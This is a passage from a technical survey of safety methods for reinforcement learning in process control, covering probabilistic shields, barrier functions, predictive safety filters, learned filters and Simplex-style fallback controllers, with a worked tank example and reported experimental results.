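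A shield can guard against the worst case only if the available controls can keep the system safe in that case. If surges in the level-controlled tank could reach 4 points a minute, the maximal safe set would be empty, because the tank can lose at most 3 points a minute. The calculation does not account for how often such surges occur, so engineers who know that large surges are rare may prefer to accept a small probability of failure.

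Koenighofer and colleagues describe the usual probabilistic shield. For each action, it calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps if every later action is as safe as possible. It allows the action if this probability is at most ε.

The period has to be finite because a failure with the same small probability every hour is almost certain to happen eventually. Over an unlimited period, the shield would therefore be almost as strict as the worst-case version.

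Allowing some risk can improve performance. Koenighofer and colleagues simulated a delivery drone that had a 5 percent chance of being blown off course at each move. With ε at 3 or 5 percent over 20 steps, the drone kept to a fairly direct route between the buildings, but with ε at zero it had to fly all the way round them and earned a lower reward. The two shields that allowed some risk also led to faster learning and higher rewards than no shield.

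But this kind of shield doesn't enforce its own limit. Suppose a risky action fails with 10 percent probability and the limit ε is also 10 percent. The shield allows the action because the agent could avoid any further risk afterwards. If the action doesn't fail, the shield applies the same test and allows it again. After four such steps, the cumulative probability of failure is 34 percent. Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge and accept this problem, because shields that count past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

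A common variant, the δ-shield, blocks an action if its risk exceeds a set multiple of the risk of the safest available action. Heck and colleagues show that it guarantees no particular level of safety either. Another weakness is that when a risk-free action is available, the shield blocks every action that carries any risk, because any multiple of zero is zero.

Heck and colleagues then prove that this difficulty cannot always be avoided. An ideal shield would keep every agent within the permitted probability of failure and never interfere with an agent that already stays within it. The ordinary shield does both when the permitted probability is zero, but for any value strictly between 0 and 1, there are plants for which no shield can do both.

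The proof uses a reactor model with only five states. The reactor receives feed A or feed B with equal probability. With either feed, the agent can run the reactor normally, which is safe, or take a shortcut that is certain to overheat it. The permitted probability of overheating is 50 percent, so an agent may take the shortcut with one feed but not with both. When feed A arrives and the agent chooses the shortcut, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done with feed B. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with an acceptable agent that takes it only with feed A. If the shield allows it, it must block the shortcut whenever feed B arrives to stay within the limit, which interferes with an acceptable agent that takes it only with feed B.

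A shield must compromise between leaving acceptable agents alone and limiting risk, and Heck and colleagues construct shields for different compromises. An optimistic shield never interferes with an acceptable agent but may let an unacceptable one through. A pessimistic shield always keeps the risk within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed practically nothing beyond what a worst-case shield allows. Between the two are saturated shields, which respect the limit and can't allow any more behaviour without breaking it. In the reactor example, one saturated shield allows the shortcut only with feed A, and another allows it only with feed B.

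Heck and colleagues build such a shield from records of the agent's choices. They add a choice to the allowed list only if the worst agent the enlarged list permits would stay within the limit. They can do this offline from a log or online between runs. In the online case, the shield blocks a new choice the first time and may allow it in the next run. Updating the shield during a run would break the guarantee. The reactor's shield could then allow the shortcut for whichever feed had just arrived, and the reactor would overheat every time.

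The shields were tested on small discrete models. The table shows results for two agents trained only for reward. One manages the power of a battery-run device with a failure limit of 5 percent, and the other flies a drone with a limit of 20 percent.

| Shield | Power manager: failures | Power manager: actions allowed | Drone: failures | Drone: actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 100% | 24% | 100% |
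| Worst-case | 0% | 77% | 0% | 21% |
| δ-shield (additive version) | 48% | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Built online | 4.7% | 84% | 16% | 54% |
| Built from a log | 5.0% | 85% | 20% | 66% |

In these two cases, the δ-shield had no effect, while the new shields stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the worst-case shield. But for a drone that moved at random, the new shields allowed about 72 percent of actions, the same as the worst-case shield. On the largest model, with 87,000 states, the online shield could still handle 900 queries a second, far more than a process plant needs.

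### Safe sets estimated from data

All these shields need a model of the plant that gives its transition probabilities, or at least its possible transitions. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) estimates a safe set from recorded transitions instead. From every state in the set, some policy keeps the plant inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

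The method uses a second probability, the confidence η, because the data may be misleading. With ε at 1 percent and η at 95 percent, the method has at most a 5 percent chance of certifying a set that doesn't meet the definition. Even if the set meets the definition, the plant's randomness can cause a failure in up to 1 percent of N-step periods.

The calculation again works backwards, but with a cautious estimate in place of the true probabilities:

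cautious estimate = fitted probability of staying in the set − margin for limited data − margin for the grid

The margin for limited data is large for states and actions with few records, so the method leaves those states out of the safe set until more data arrive. The grid margin accounts for the error from calculating only at certain points of a continuous state space.

Hashimoto and colleagues certify each candidate safe set with new data, collected independently by a fixed policy, rather than with the data used to find it. A search through many candidates tends to pick one that looks good partly by luck, and checking it against the same data would not correct for that. The method only enlarges an existing safe set, so the plant needs one to begin with. It also assumes that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known functions, which the designer has to choose well.

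They tested the approach on a modified version of a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Only 9 of 30 training runs were free of violations without the shield, while all 30 were with it, for each of two learning algorithms. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 with the other. The drop may be due to chance, though the researchers point out that a car kept away from the edges has less room to build up momentum.

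Thirty runs without a failure are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10 percent per run. The researchers also tuned the data margin instead of deriving it from a chosen confidence, so the experiment doesn't directly test the theoretical guarantee. Their shield looked one step ahead, and ε applied to each step. At one step a minute, an ε of one in a thousand guarantees only a 24 percent chance of staying in the safe set for a whole day.

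### Why exact computation stops at a few variables

The car has two state variables, position and speed, and the researchers covered them with a grid of 200 by 30 points. Exact methods rarely go far beyond that. The standard one for continuous plants is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which gives each state a value V:

V(state) = the smallest future distance from the limit, if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible

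The maximal safe set consists of the states whose value is zero or more. In the tank without surges, level 90 with an inflow of 2 has a value of 9, because the level will peak at 91. Level 98 with an inflow of 3 has a value of −1. For a continuous plant, V is the solution of a differential equation, which a computer normally solves on a grid.

The grid becomes impractically large as variables are added. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calculates its size for 101 grid points per variable. Two variables need 10,201 points, four need more than 100 million, and six need more than a trillion, which would take several terabytes to store. The computer also has to consider every combination of actions at each point. For a plant with two valves that have 101 settings each, that is 10,201 combinations per point.

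Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is practical for up to about five variables, according to both *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022). Process plants easily exceed this limit. A model of a distillation column that tracks one concentration on each of 30 trays would need about 10⁶⁰ grid points.

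Shields for discrete models have the same limitation. Koenighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle billions of states, but a billion states covers only four or five variables at 101 points each.

One solution is to leave variables out of the model. A shield needs only those that affect safety, and these may be few even in a complicated plant. For example, the hot-water shield ignores the heater's energy use, even though the agent is trying to reduce it. Chen and Tomlin show that the plant can also be split into parts without losing accuracy, if the parts don't influence each other. For two unconnected tanks with two variables each, two grids of 10,201 points replace one of 100 million. Two tanks in series wouldn't qualify, because one drains into the other.

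Other methods give up exactness. DeepReach, for example, approximates V with a neural network instead of a grid, but an error near the boundary could make a lost state look safe, so the result needs a separate check. Predictive safety filters, which also handle continuous actions, avoid computing a large safe set in advance. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), they search at each step for a backup plan that leads from the current state to a small set already known to be safe.

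### A chemical reactor

Few researchers have combined invariant sets with reinforcement learning in process control. Bo, Yin and Liu (2023) note in *Control Invariant Set Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* that most of the work has been in robotics. The detailed study by Bo, Agyeman and colleagues uses a simulated 100-litre stirred reactor with two state variables, few enough to calculate the invariant set exactly.

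The reaction in the tank gives off heat, and a cooling jacket removes it. The tank temperature has to stay between 345 and 355 K, and the reactant concentration between 0 and 1 mole per litre. The agent sets the coolant temperature, from 285 to 315 K, every 6 seconds.

From many states within these limits, the reactor will eventually leave them whatever the controller does. By the model's equations, at 350 K and more than 0.65 moles per litre, the reaction produces heat faster than even the coldest coolant can remove it. Below 0.35 moles per litre, the reactor cools down even with the warmest coolant. In both cases the temperature is heading for a limit, even from the middle of its range, and the backward calculation determines whether the concentration will change soon enough to stop it. The maximal safe set covers the whole temperature range but only part of the concentration range. Bo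 and colleagues store it as a list of linear inequalities, so checking whether a state belongs to it is quick.

They first used the set to improve training. The agent earned 10,000 points for every step that stayed in the set and lost 1,000 for leaving it. Each run began inside the set, and whenever the agent left it, the simulator returned the reactor to its previous state so the agent could try again. This kept the agent from practising in states where every action fails.

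| Training runs | Failures when training used the safe set | Failures when training used only the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.42% | 34.30% |
| 30,000 | 6.55% | 19.83% |
| 50,000 | 4.84% | 14.58% |

A failure here is a 200-step test run in which the reactor left the safe set. Training with knowledge of the set gave better results after 10,000 runs than training without it did after 50,000. This knowledge didn't make the agent safe, however, as failure rates among 20 agents trained in the same way on 10,000 runs ranged from 0.02 to 13.9 percent.

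To close the gap, Bo and colleagues added an override, the Safety Supervisor, which uses the model to predict the next state. If the agent's action would take the reactor out of the safe set, the supervisor blocks the action and retrains the agent on that state until it proposes a safe one. If this takes too long, the supervisor takes a safe action from a stored table. An agent that had failed in 7.91 percent of unsupervised runs completed 10,000 supervised runs without a failure. When the researchers later tested the retrained agent without the supervisor, it failed in 0.02 percent of runs.

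A repeat of the experiment added random disturbances and used a smaller, robust safe set. The supervisor searched for the worst disturbance before approving each action, and again there were no failures in 10,000 runs. When it checked only the undisturbed prediction, 28 runs left the set. A correct safe set is therefore not enough if the override ignores disturbances when checking actions against it.

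The search for the worst disturbance took 0.2 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. A round of retraining took about 2 seconds, so the 6-second interval leaves time for two rounds. The proof of safety assumes unlimited retraining. In practice, the guarantee depends on the stored table, which must contain a safe action for every state where two rounds are not enough.

The simulated reactor obeyed the same equations as the supervisor's model, and the disturbances stayed within the assumed range. Under those conditions, the mathematics already rules out failures, so their absence in the test mainly confirms that the software works.

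The study also gives some indication of how much production is lost. Agents trained both to maximise production and to stay in the set scored about 2 percent higher on production than an agent trained for safety alone. But they kept well away from the most productive steady state, at 0.41 moles per litre and 354.98 K. By the study's measure, holding the reactor there would yield about a fifth more than these agents achieved. Much of that gain was not achievable, since this point is only 0.02 K below the temperature limit and a small disturbance would push the reactor over it. Bo and colleagues attribute the agents' caution to the balance between production and safety in the reward, so the supervisor may account for little of the loss. They did not run an unsupervised agent for comparison, so the two effects cannot be separated.

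## Barrier functions and predictive safety filters

The supervisor in the reactor study blocks an unsafe action outright. When the action is a number, such as a flow or a valve position, an override can usually make it safe with a small change. A safety filter finds the actions that are safe in the plant's present state and sends the one nearest to the agent's choice. A barrier filter does this by checking an inequality at the present state, while a predictive filter plans several steps ahead.

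### The barrier inequality

Suppose for now that the agent directly sets the tank's net inflow u to any value between −3 and 3 points a minute. The level then rises at the rate u, and the agent can stop the rise at any moment.

A control barrier function B(x) is zero or more when the state x is inside the safe set and negative when it is outside, so the plant stays in the safe set as long as B never drops below zero. For this tank, B can be the room left below the limit, 100 − h.

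One way to ensure this is to forbid any fall in B, but then the tank could never fill. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, let B fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

rate of change of B ≥ −α × B

Here α is a positive constant, though the general definition allows other increasing functions of B. If B starts at B₀ and the inequality always holds, then B is at least B₀ × e^(−αt) after time t, which is never negative. B counts as a control barrier function only if, in every state of the set, the actuators can deliver some action that satisfies the inequality.

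A model of the plant turns this into a rule for the action. Many plants fit the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state moves by itself and g how the action changes it. With ∇B for the slope of B in each state variable, the inequality becomes

∇B · f(x) + ∇B · g(x) u ≥ −α B(x)

In the tank, B falls at the rate u, so −u ≥ −α(100 − h), or

u ≤ α(100 − h)

At level 95 with α = 0.2, the largest permitted inflow is 1, so the filter reduces a requested inflow from 2 to 1. With α = 1, the largest permitted inflow is 5, so the filter leaves the request unchanged.

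For a controller that acts once a minute, the corresponding condition is that the next value of B is at least (1 − α) times the current one. This gives the same formula for the tank, but α must not exceed 1. With α = 2, the rule would permit an inflow of 2 at level 99, which would raise the level to 101 a minute later.

A small α reduces reward only slightly in this tank. If the level starts at 95 and the agent's proposed inflow is always 2, the level reaches 100 in three minutes with α = 1 and approaches it gradually with α = 0.2. Over an hour, the slower approach reduces the total reward by about 16 points out of nearly 6,000.

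### The nearest permitted action

When the agent controls several flows at once, the filter finds the nearest permitted combination by solving a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_agent‖² subject to the barrier inequality and the actuator limits

This is a quadratic programme, with a quadratic objective and linear conditions. The barrier inequality is linear in u because the filter evaluates B, f and g at the present state, which makes them fixed numbers. Ames and colleagues report that controllers built on similar programmes have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on model cars.

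"Nearest" means the smallest correction, whatever its effect on the reward. Suppose a hot and a cold feed fill the tank and their total inflow must be at most 1. If the agent asks for 1.5 of hot and 0.5 of cold, the filter subtracts 0.5 from each, regardless of which feed earns money.

Ames and colleagues add a performance target to the same programme as a second condition, which can be relaxed when it conflicts with safety. They demonstrated the method in simulations of adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

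### Disturbances

The barrier inequality also applies beyond the limit. If something pushes the tank to 102, the rule with α = 0.2 requires an inflow of −0.4 or less, which drains the tank back towards 100. This correction helps against disturbances, but *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves only that a disturbed plant stays within an enlarged version of the safe set.

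The enlargement can be large. Suppose a lasting surge adds 1 point a minute to the level and the agent always takes the largest permitted inflow. The level then settles at 100 + 1/α, where the drainage required by the rule equals the surge. That is 101 with α = 1, but 105, the brim of the tank, with the seemingly more cautious α = 0.2.

A designer who knows the largest surge can subtract it from the permitted inflow:

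u ≤ α(100 − h) − 1

The level then stays at or below 100 even during the surge. In calm conditions, however, it settles at 99 with α = 1 and at 95 with α = 0.2, so protection against the same surge reduces the reward by 1 percent and 5 percent respectively.

### When the valve moves slowly

In the original tank, the agent can change the inflow by only one point a minute, and the simple rule fails. At level 95, with an inflow of 2 and α = 1, the rule permits an inflow of up to 5, so the agent may raise it to 3. This takes the tank to level 98 with an inflow of 3, which is already a lost state. At level 100, the rule requires an inflow of zero, but the valve can only reduce it to 1.

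The function 100 − h is not a valid barrier function for this plant, because in some states no available action satisfies the inequality. In continuous time, the level's rate of change is the present inflow, and the valve command affects only how the inflow changes later. The command u therefore does not appear in the inequality, so the agent's choice of u cannot affect whether it holds.

A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier. In this tank, any α up to 1/3 always leaves a permitted action if the rule has held from the start. However, a smaller α also shrinks the operating region. With an inflow of 3 and α = 0.2, the rule can be satisfied only at levels up to 90, although the plant is safe up to 97.

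A better remedy is to include the inflow in the barrier function:

B = 100 − h − v(v − 1)/2 for an inflow v of 1 or more

The last term is the tank's braking distance, the unavoidable rise that also determined its safe set. B is at least zero exactly when the state is in the maximal safe set.

This function was easy to find because the tank has only two variables and its braking distance is a simple sum. Ames and colleagues give a general method for plants whose actions take effect with this kind of delay, but it assumes that actions have no limits. In 2016, they called the design of barrier functions for limited actions an open question. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) still says that constructing a valid barrier function requires much manual work and restrictive assumptions.

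### Planning an escape

A predictive safety filter needs no formula for the braking distance, because it computes a braking plan afresh at every step. It uses the same machinery as model predictive control, but its objective is to stay close to the agent's action instead of running the plant well. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), the filter works like this:

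1. It measures the state and receives the agent's action.
2. Using a model of the plant, it searches for a sequence of N actions that keeps all predicted states within the limits. The sequence must end in a terminal set, a region where a simple, known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely.
3. Among all such sequences, it picks the one whose first action is nearest to the agent's. If a sequence can begin with the agent's own action, that action passes unchanged.
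4. It sends the first action to the plant and stores the rest as a backup plan.
5. If the next search finds no sequence, it continues with the backup plan. At the end of that plan, the terminal set's controller takes over.

In the original tank, the terminal set can be all states with a level of at most 100 and an inflow of zero or less. The best braking plan is to cut the inflow by one point every minute. At level 95 with an inflow of 2, the three possible actions lead to these predictions:

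| Agent's action | Predicted levels, with braking from the second minute | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the inflow to 3 | 98, 100, 101 | reject |
| Hold it at 2 | 97, 98, 98 | accept |
| Cut it to 1 | 96, 96 | accept |

If the agent proposes raising the inflow, the filter holds it at 2 because that is the nearest action with a safe plan.

The terminal set is essential. Without it, a filter that looked only two minutes ahead would let the agent raise the inflow, since 98 and 100 are both within the limit. When the terminal set is included, a short plan makes the filter stricter, because the filter rejects any action after which the tank needs longer than the plan to reach a standstill. In this tank, four-minute plans are long enough for the filter to allow exactly the actions that the maximal safe set allows.

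### Allowing for an imperfect model

The argument so far assumes that the plant follows the model exactly. To allow for surges of up to 1 point a minute, the filter can lower the limit in its plan by 1 point in the first minute, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. Holding the inflow at 2 then fails because the third predicted level is 98, above the lowered limit of 97.

A controller can correct some of the deviation at each step, so the margin need not grow by the full amount every time. Wabersich and Zeilinger let each step add a little less than the one before, by a factor that depends on how quickly the plant can return to a planned path. In their experiment, the margins still removed 38 percent of the permitted range by the end of a 20-step plan. With the same settings, a 58-step plan would have no room left.

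The predictive safety filter provably keeps the plant within its limits at all times with a chosen probability, if four conditions hold. A feasible plan must exist at the start, the terminal set must be truly safe, the plant must be able to steer back towards a planned path, and the model's errors must be small enough for the margins. To meet the last condition, the filter keeps its plans out of regions where the model is too uncertain.

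The experiment used a simulated pendulum, a standard toy problem. The agent had to swing it upright, to 180 degrees, without going past 185. It succeeded after eight attempts and 30 seconds of simulated time without breaking any limits. The same learning method broke them when it ran without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. The researchers chose the margins by trial in simulation, so the result supports the method but does not test the theorem.

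A small error can leave the filter with no feasible plan. If an unexpected surge puts the tank at level 98 with an inflow of 3, no sequence of control actions keeps the level within the limit, and the old backup plan no longer works. Wabersich and Zeilinger's later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), adds a second optimisation that allows the limits to be exceeded at a penalty, so it always has a solution. It steers the plant back towards states in which the original filter works. In the tank example, it cuts the inflow as fast as possible, and the level reaches 101 before the tank drains.

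### What the two designs require

| | Barrier filter | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared in advance | a barrier function valid throughout the operating region | a small terminal set and a controller for it |
| Model | must predict the immediate effect of an action | must stay accurate over the whole plan |
| Disturbances | a bound on their effect on B at each step | a bound on the error that builds up during the plan |
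| Calculation at each step | a small quadratic programme | an optimisation over every action in the plan |
| Guarantee | B never falls below zero | a safe plan exists at every step |

A plant that already uses model predictive control has much of what a predictive filter needs: a model, a list of limits and a computer that solves such optimization problems. The terminal set is also often easy to supply. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest using the region around a stable steady state, and operators of a continuous process usually know such a state.

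Solver time matters less in process control than in robotics, because a robot may need a decision every few milliseconds, while an agent that chooses setpoints acts every few minutes. But solver time is hard to predict, and a large nonlinear model can take far longer than the small examples in the literature, so the filter needs its backup plan ready whenever the solver runs late.

### Intervening earlier to intervene less

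A barrier filter minimizes only the current correction, which can lead to large corrections later. If effort is measured as the square of a correction's size, three corrections of size 1 require a total effort of 3, while a single late correction of size 3 requires 9.

Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, train a neural network to estimate the total future intervention effort from any state. Their filter penalises an action if the effort it takes now, plus the change it causes in the estimated future effort, exceeds a tolerance. The filter may therefore correct an action that the barrier inequality permits. The inequality remains a hard constraint, so an error in the network can waste effort but cannot make the filter accept an action that the inequality forbids.

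The test was a simplified simulation of a small quadcopter flying around two fixed obstacles. The predictive filter in the comparison also satisfied the barrier inequality and minimised the total effort over its 15-step plan.

| Filter | Mean intervention effort over 100 flights | Mean time per decision | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.3 ms | 7 ms |
| Barrier filter with learned estimate | 101.3 | 3.3 ms | 38 ms |
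| Predictive filter | 83.8 | 25 ms | 81 ms |

The learned estimate cut the effort by 49.5 percent and helped in all 100 flights. Two networks trained from other random starting points gave reductions of 50.6 and 49.2 percent. In one flight that Autenrieb and colleagues examine closely, a slight correction at the start reduced the total from 218 to 94, and the smallest distance to an obstacle grew from 6 to 22 centimetres.

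All the filters brought the aircraft safely to its goal in every flight, so the saving did not change the outcome. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing. The network's estimate also applies to only one fixed controller, so designers would have to retrain the network whenever a learning agent's policy changed much. On these figures, the predictive filter would be the best of the three for a process plant, where 81 milliseconds hardly matter.

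### When the network decides what is safe

Other researchers train a neural network to learn the safety condition. This removes the need to design a barrier function by hand, and often the need for a model of the plant, but the safety proof is lost. As with DeepReach, an error near the boundary can make a state look safe when failure is already unavoidable. In the tank, this happens if the network overestimates the barrier value by one point at level 98 with an inflow of 3.

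In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train one network to estimate the worst future harm after a given action, assuming the safest possible behaviour from then on. A second network learns to correct the agent's action. Its training penalises the size of the correction and, much more heavily, any predicted harm. When no safe action exists, the harm penalty pushes this second network towards the least harmful one.

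The main test of FAITH used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to walk without entering a protected area. The test compared FAITH with a barrier filter based on a much simpler model of the robot's movement, with 4,096 runs for each.

| Controller | Safe runs | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Barrier filter, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Barrier filter, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
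| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |

FAITH kept 97 percent of the unfiltered return and failed in about two runs. The barrier filter with α = 1 earned almost the same return and failed in about twelve. When the researchers pushed the robot at the start of each run, FAITH was safe in 85.5 percent of runs and the best barrier filter in 84.5 percent, a difference that chance could explain. FAITH's return was about 30 percent lower in these runs because the robot fell away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance.

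The safety of the learned filter also depends on the weight of the harm penalty. On a toy problem with one position and one speed, cutting the weight to a quarter of the chosen value reduced the share of safe runs from 100 percent to almost zero. Choosing a penalty is therefore still difficult, as it is in constrained training, but the choice now affects the filter instead of the agent.

The agent also performed better when it was trained with the filter in place. In a simulated car task, its return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when it learned without regard to the filter's corrections. Zhang and colleagues state that their controller has no formal guarantee. They demonstrated it on a real humanoid robot but reported no failure statistics.

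### Learning a filter without breaking the plant

To learn what is unsafe, a network normally needs examples of failure, which a plant cannot afford to supply. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, produce the failures inside a learned model. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, repeats a cycle:

1. Fit several models to the data collected so far. Where their predictions disagree, treat the region as forbidden.
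2. Train a filter inside these models to avoid both failures and forbidden regions.
3. Let the agent act in the real system under the filter, and record what happens.
4. Add the new data and start again. The models now agree over a wider region, so the next filter is less strict.

Dyna-SAuR's first batch of data can come from the logs of any existing controller, which would suit an industrial site, but its tests used a pole-balancing cart and a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables. Over ten training runs on each, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the standard Lagrangian method and two other learning methods. No run on the cart had more than one failure. A comparable method without a safety mechanism consistently earned higher returns than Dyna-SAuR.

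Eisele and colleagues point out that safety carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate in the regions treated as known. Models that agree can all be wrong, for instance about a fault that never occurred during data collection. In the walking robot, the known region also grew slowly, and performance stagnated.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a network to predict only whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay up for the next H steps, an outcome they can read directly from recorded runs. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best on unfamiliar ground. At 50 steps, the predictions became harder to learn and too pessimistic, so the filter intervened more and returns fell.

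Their filter consists of several networks and uses the more pessimistic predictions, which makes it act earlier when the networks disagree. But disagreement also shrinks the correction:

correction = shortfall × a / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

The shortfall is how far the agent's action misses the safety condition, a is the direction in which predicted safety improves fastest, σ measures disagreement between the networks, and λ is a fixed weight. If ‖a‖² and σ²/λ both equal 1, the filter makes only half the correction it would make if the networks agreed. This avoids large corrections based on unreliable predictions, but it also makes the condition loosest in unfamiliar states. In the simulations, the robot still succeeded more often with this filter than with no filter or a learned barrier function under random pushes, faulty actions and uneven ground.

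### Checking a learned filter afterwards

A general neural network is hard to verify because its output follows no simple rule. Yin and colleagues therefore give their network the structure of a small quadratic programme, like that of a predictive filter, and use reinforcement learning to set the numbers in its constraints. Training does not require equations describing the plant.

After training, a verifier can search all states in the claimed safe set and all possible agent actions for the combination that takes the plant furthest outside the set. If even this worst case leaves the plant inside, the filter will keep it safe from then on. Finding the exact worst case is hard, so Yin and colleagues propose an easier calculation that bounds it. If the bound is within the set, the filter is proven safe, but a filter that fails this test may still be safe.

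One of their three simulated test systems resembles a process plant, with four connected water tanks, two pumps and limits on the water levels. A conventional controller with added random errors stood in for the untrustworthy agent.

| Filter | Steps in violation, largest errors | Total correction | Calculations per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | – | – |
| Predictive filter with a model | 0% | 9.3 | 2,570,000 |
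| Ordinary neural network | 0% | 54.9 | 86,700 |
| Learned quadratic programme | 0% | 25.3 | 21,500 |

The learned filter needed about 120 times less computation than the predictive filter but corrected the controller nearly three times as much. It succeeded most clearly on the cart with a pole, where it still prevented every violation when the errors were largest and the predictive filter could no longer find a solution. The predictive filter was at a disadvantage in that test because it used a linear approximation of the cart, while the simulator used the full model.

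The proposed proof requires an exact linear model of the plant, which the training was meant to make unnecessary, and does not yet allow for disturbances. It also assumes that the filter solves its quadratic programme completely, but the filter saves much of its computation by stopping early, typically after about ten iterations. Yin and colleagues report no completed proof for any of their three filters. For the four tanks, the evidence is 100 simulated runs without a violation, which is still compatible with a failure rate of 3 percent.

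## Falling back to a conventional controller

Engineers have to build a barrier function, a terminal set or a learned filter for each plant. But most plants already have a conventional controller that their operators trust, and an override can hand control to it when the agent's next action would be dangerous. The heating network in Darmstadt does this when the temperature in its buffer tank leaves a fixed range, and Google's data-centre cooling can fall back from its agent to on-site rules. Timing the switch is hard, because a fallback controller that takes over too late can't prevent the violation.

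### The Simplex architecture

In Simplex, the best-known design of this kind, a trusted controller stays ready to take over if new software misbehaves. Its developers originally wanted to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely during operation. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented it as a way to install new control software in a running plant. They describe a factory where researchers had improved yield and quality on a pilot plant, but the line manager blocked the change because the last edit to the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

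When the new software is a learning agent, the architecture has these parts:

- an advanced controller, here the agent, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe
- a baseline controller, here the fallback controller, which is simple enough to verify
- a decision module, which checks each action the agent proposes and sends the plant either that action or the fallback's

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, compares the decision module's task with checking the output of a sorting program. A computer can easily verify that a list is in order, but it may be unable to tell whether a control command is correct. It can still check whether the fallback could rescue the plant after that command, which is enough for safety. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and complex. Its secondary controller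 uses control laws developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

For a plant, those conditions form the recoverable region R of the fallback:

for every state x in R, x is within the limits and the fallback's action leads to a next state in R

The maximal safe set is controlled-invariant, meaning that from every state in it, some action keeps the plant inside. In the recoverable region, that action must be the one the fallback controller would take, so the region lies inside the maximal safe set and can be much smaller.

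Aerospace engineers call both Simplex and the barrier filters run time assurance. In such a system, the primary controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings and three radio calls from the instructor had no effect. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

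### What the guarantee rests on

The proof that a Simplex system is safe needs the following premises:

1. The plant starts in the recoverable region.
2. From every state in that region, the fallback keeps the plant within its limits and inside the region.
3. Before each action, the decision module predicts every state the plant could reach by the next decision. It lets the agent act only if all of them are in the region.
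4. The measured state is accurate, or the module allows for the error.
5. The module and the fallback run on time, and no fault in the agent's software can corrupt them.

At each decision, either the module has confirmed that the agent's action keeps the plant in the region, or the fallback acts and keeps it there. Since the plant starts in the region, it never leaves. This proof does not depend on how good the agent is, so engineers can retrain or replace the agent without repeating the proof.

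The longer the decision period, the earlier the module has to act. Suppose the tank's inflow is 3 points per minute and the fallback can recover from levels up to 97. If the module decides every minute, it can let the agent keep this inflow at levels up to 94. If it decides every two minutes, the agent may add 6 points before the next check, so the limit falls to 91.

A monitor that reacts to faults after they occur has a similar delay. Sha and colleagues prove a bound on this delay for a version of Simplex in which three computers monitor each other. If the computer in control breaks the rules, the others remove it within twice the longest sampling period. With one-minute sampling, that is two minutes, in which an inflow of 3 adds 6 points.

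Measurement errors also lower the ceilings. If the level reading can be wrong by 1 point, every ceiling falls by 1. An error of 1 point in the measured inflow can lower a ceiling by more. When the measured inflow is 2, the true inflow may be 3, so the ceiling falls from 99 to 97.

### A weaker fallback leaves less room

The recoverable region depends on how strongly and how soon the fallback acts. The table shows what happens when different fallbacks take over the tank at an inflow of 3.

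| Fallback | Further rise in the level | Highest recoverable level |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the valve one step every minute | 2 + 1 = 3 | 97 |
| Closes it one step every second minute, starting at once | 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 94 |
| The same, but starting a minute late | 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 9 | 91 |
| An operator who reacts after five minutes, then closes it one step a minute | 15 + 2 + 1 = 18 | 82 |
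| Leaves the valve as it is | no end | none |

The fastest fallback recovers from every state in the tank's maximal safe set. With the slower one, the decision module must reject some actions that are safe in principle. For example, at level 92 with an inflow of 2, raising the inflow leads to level 95 with an inflow of 3. The fastest fallback could then stop the rise at 98, but the slower one would let the level reach 101.

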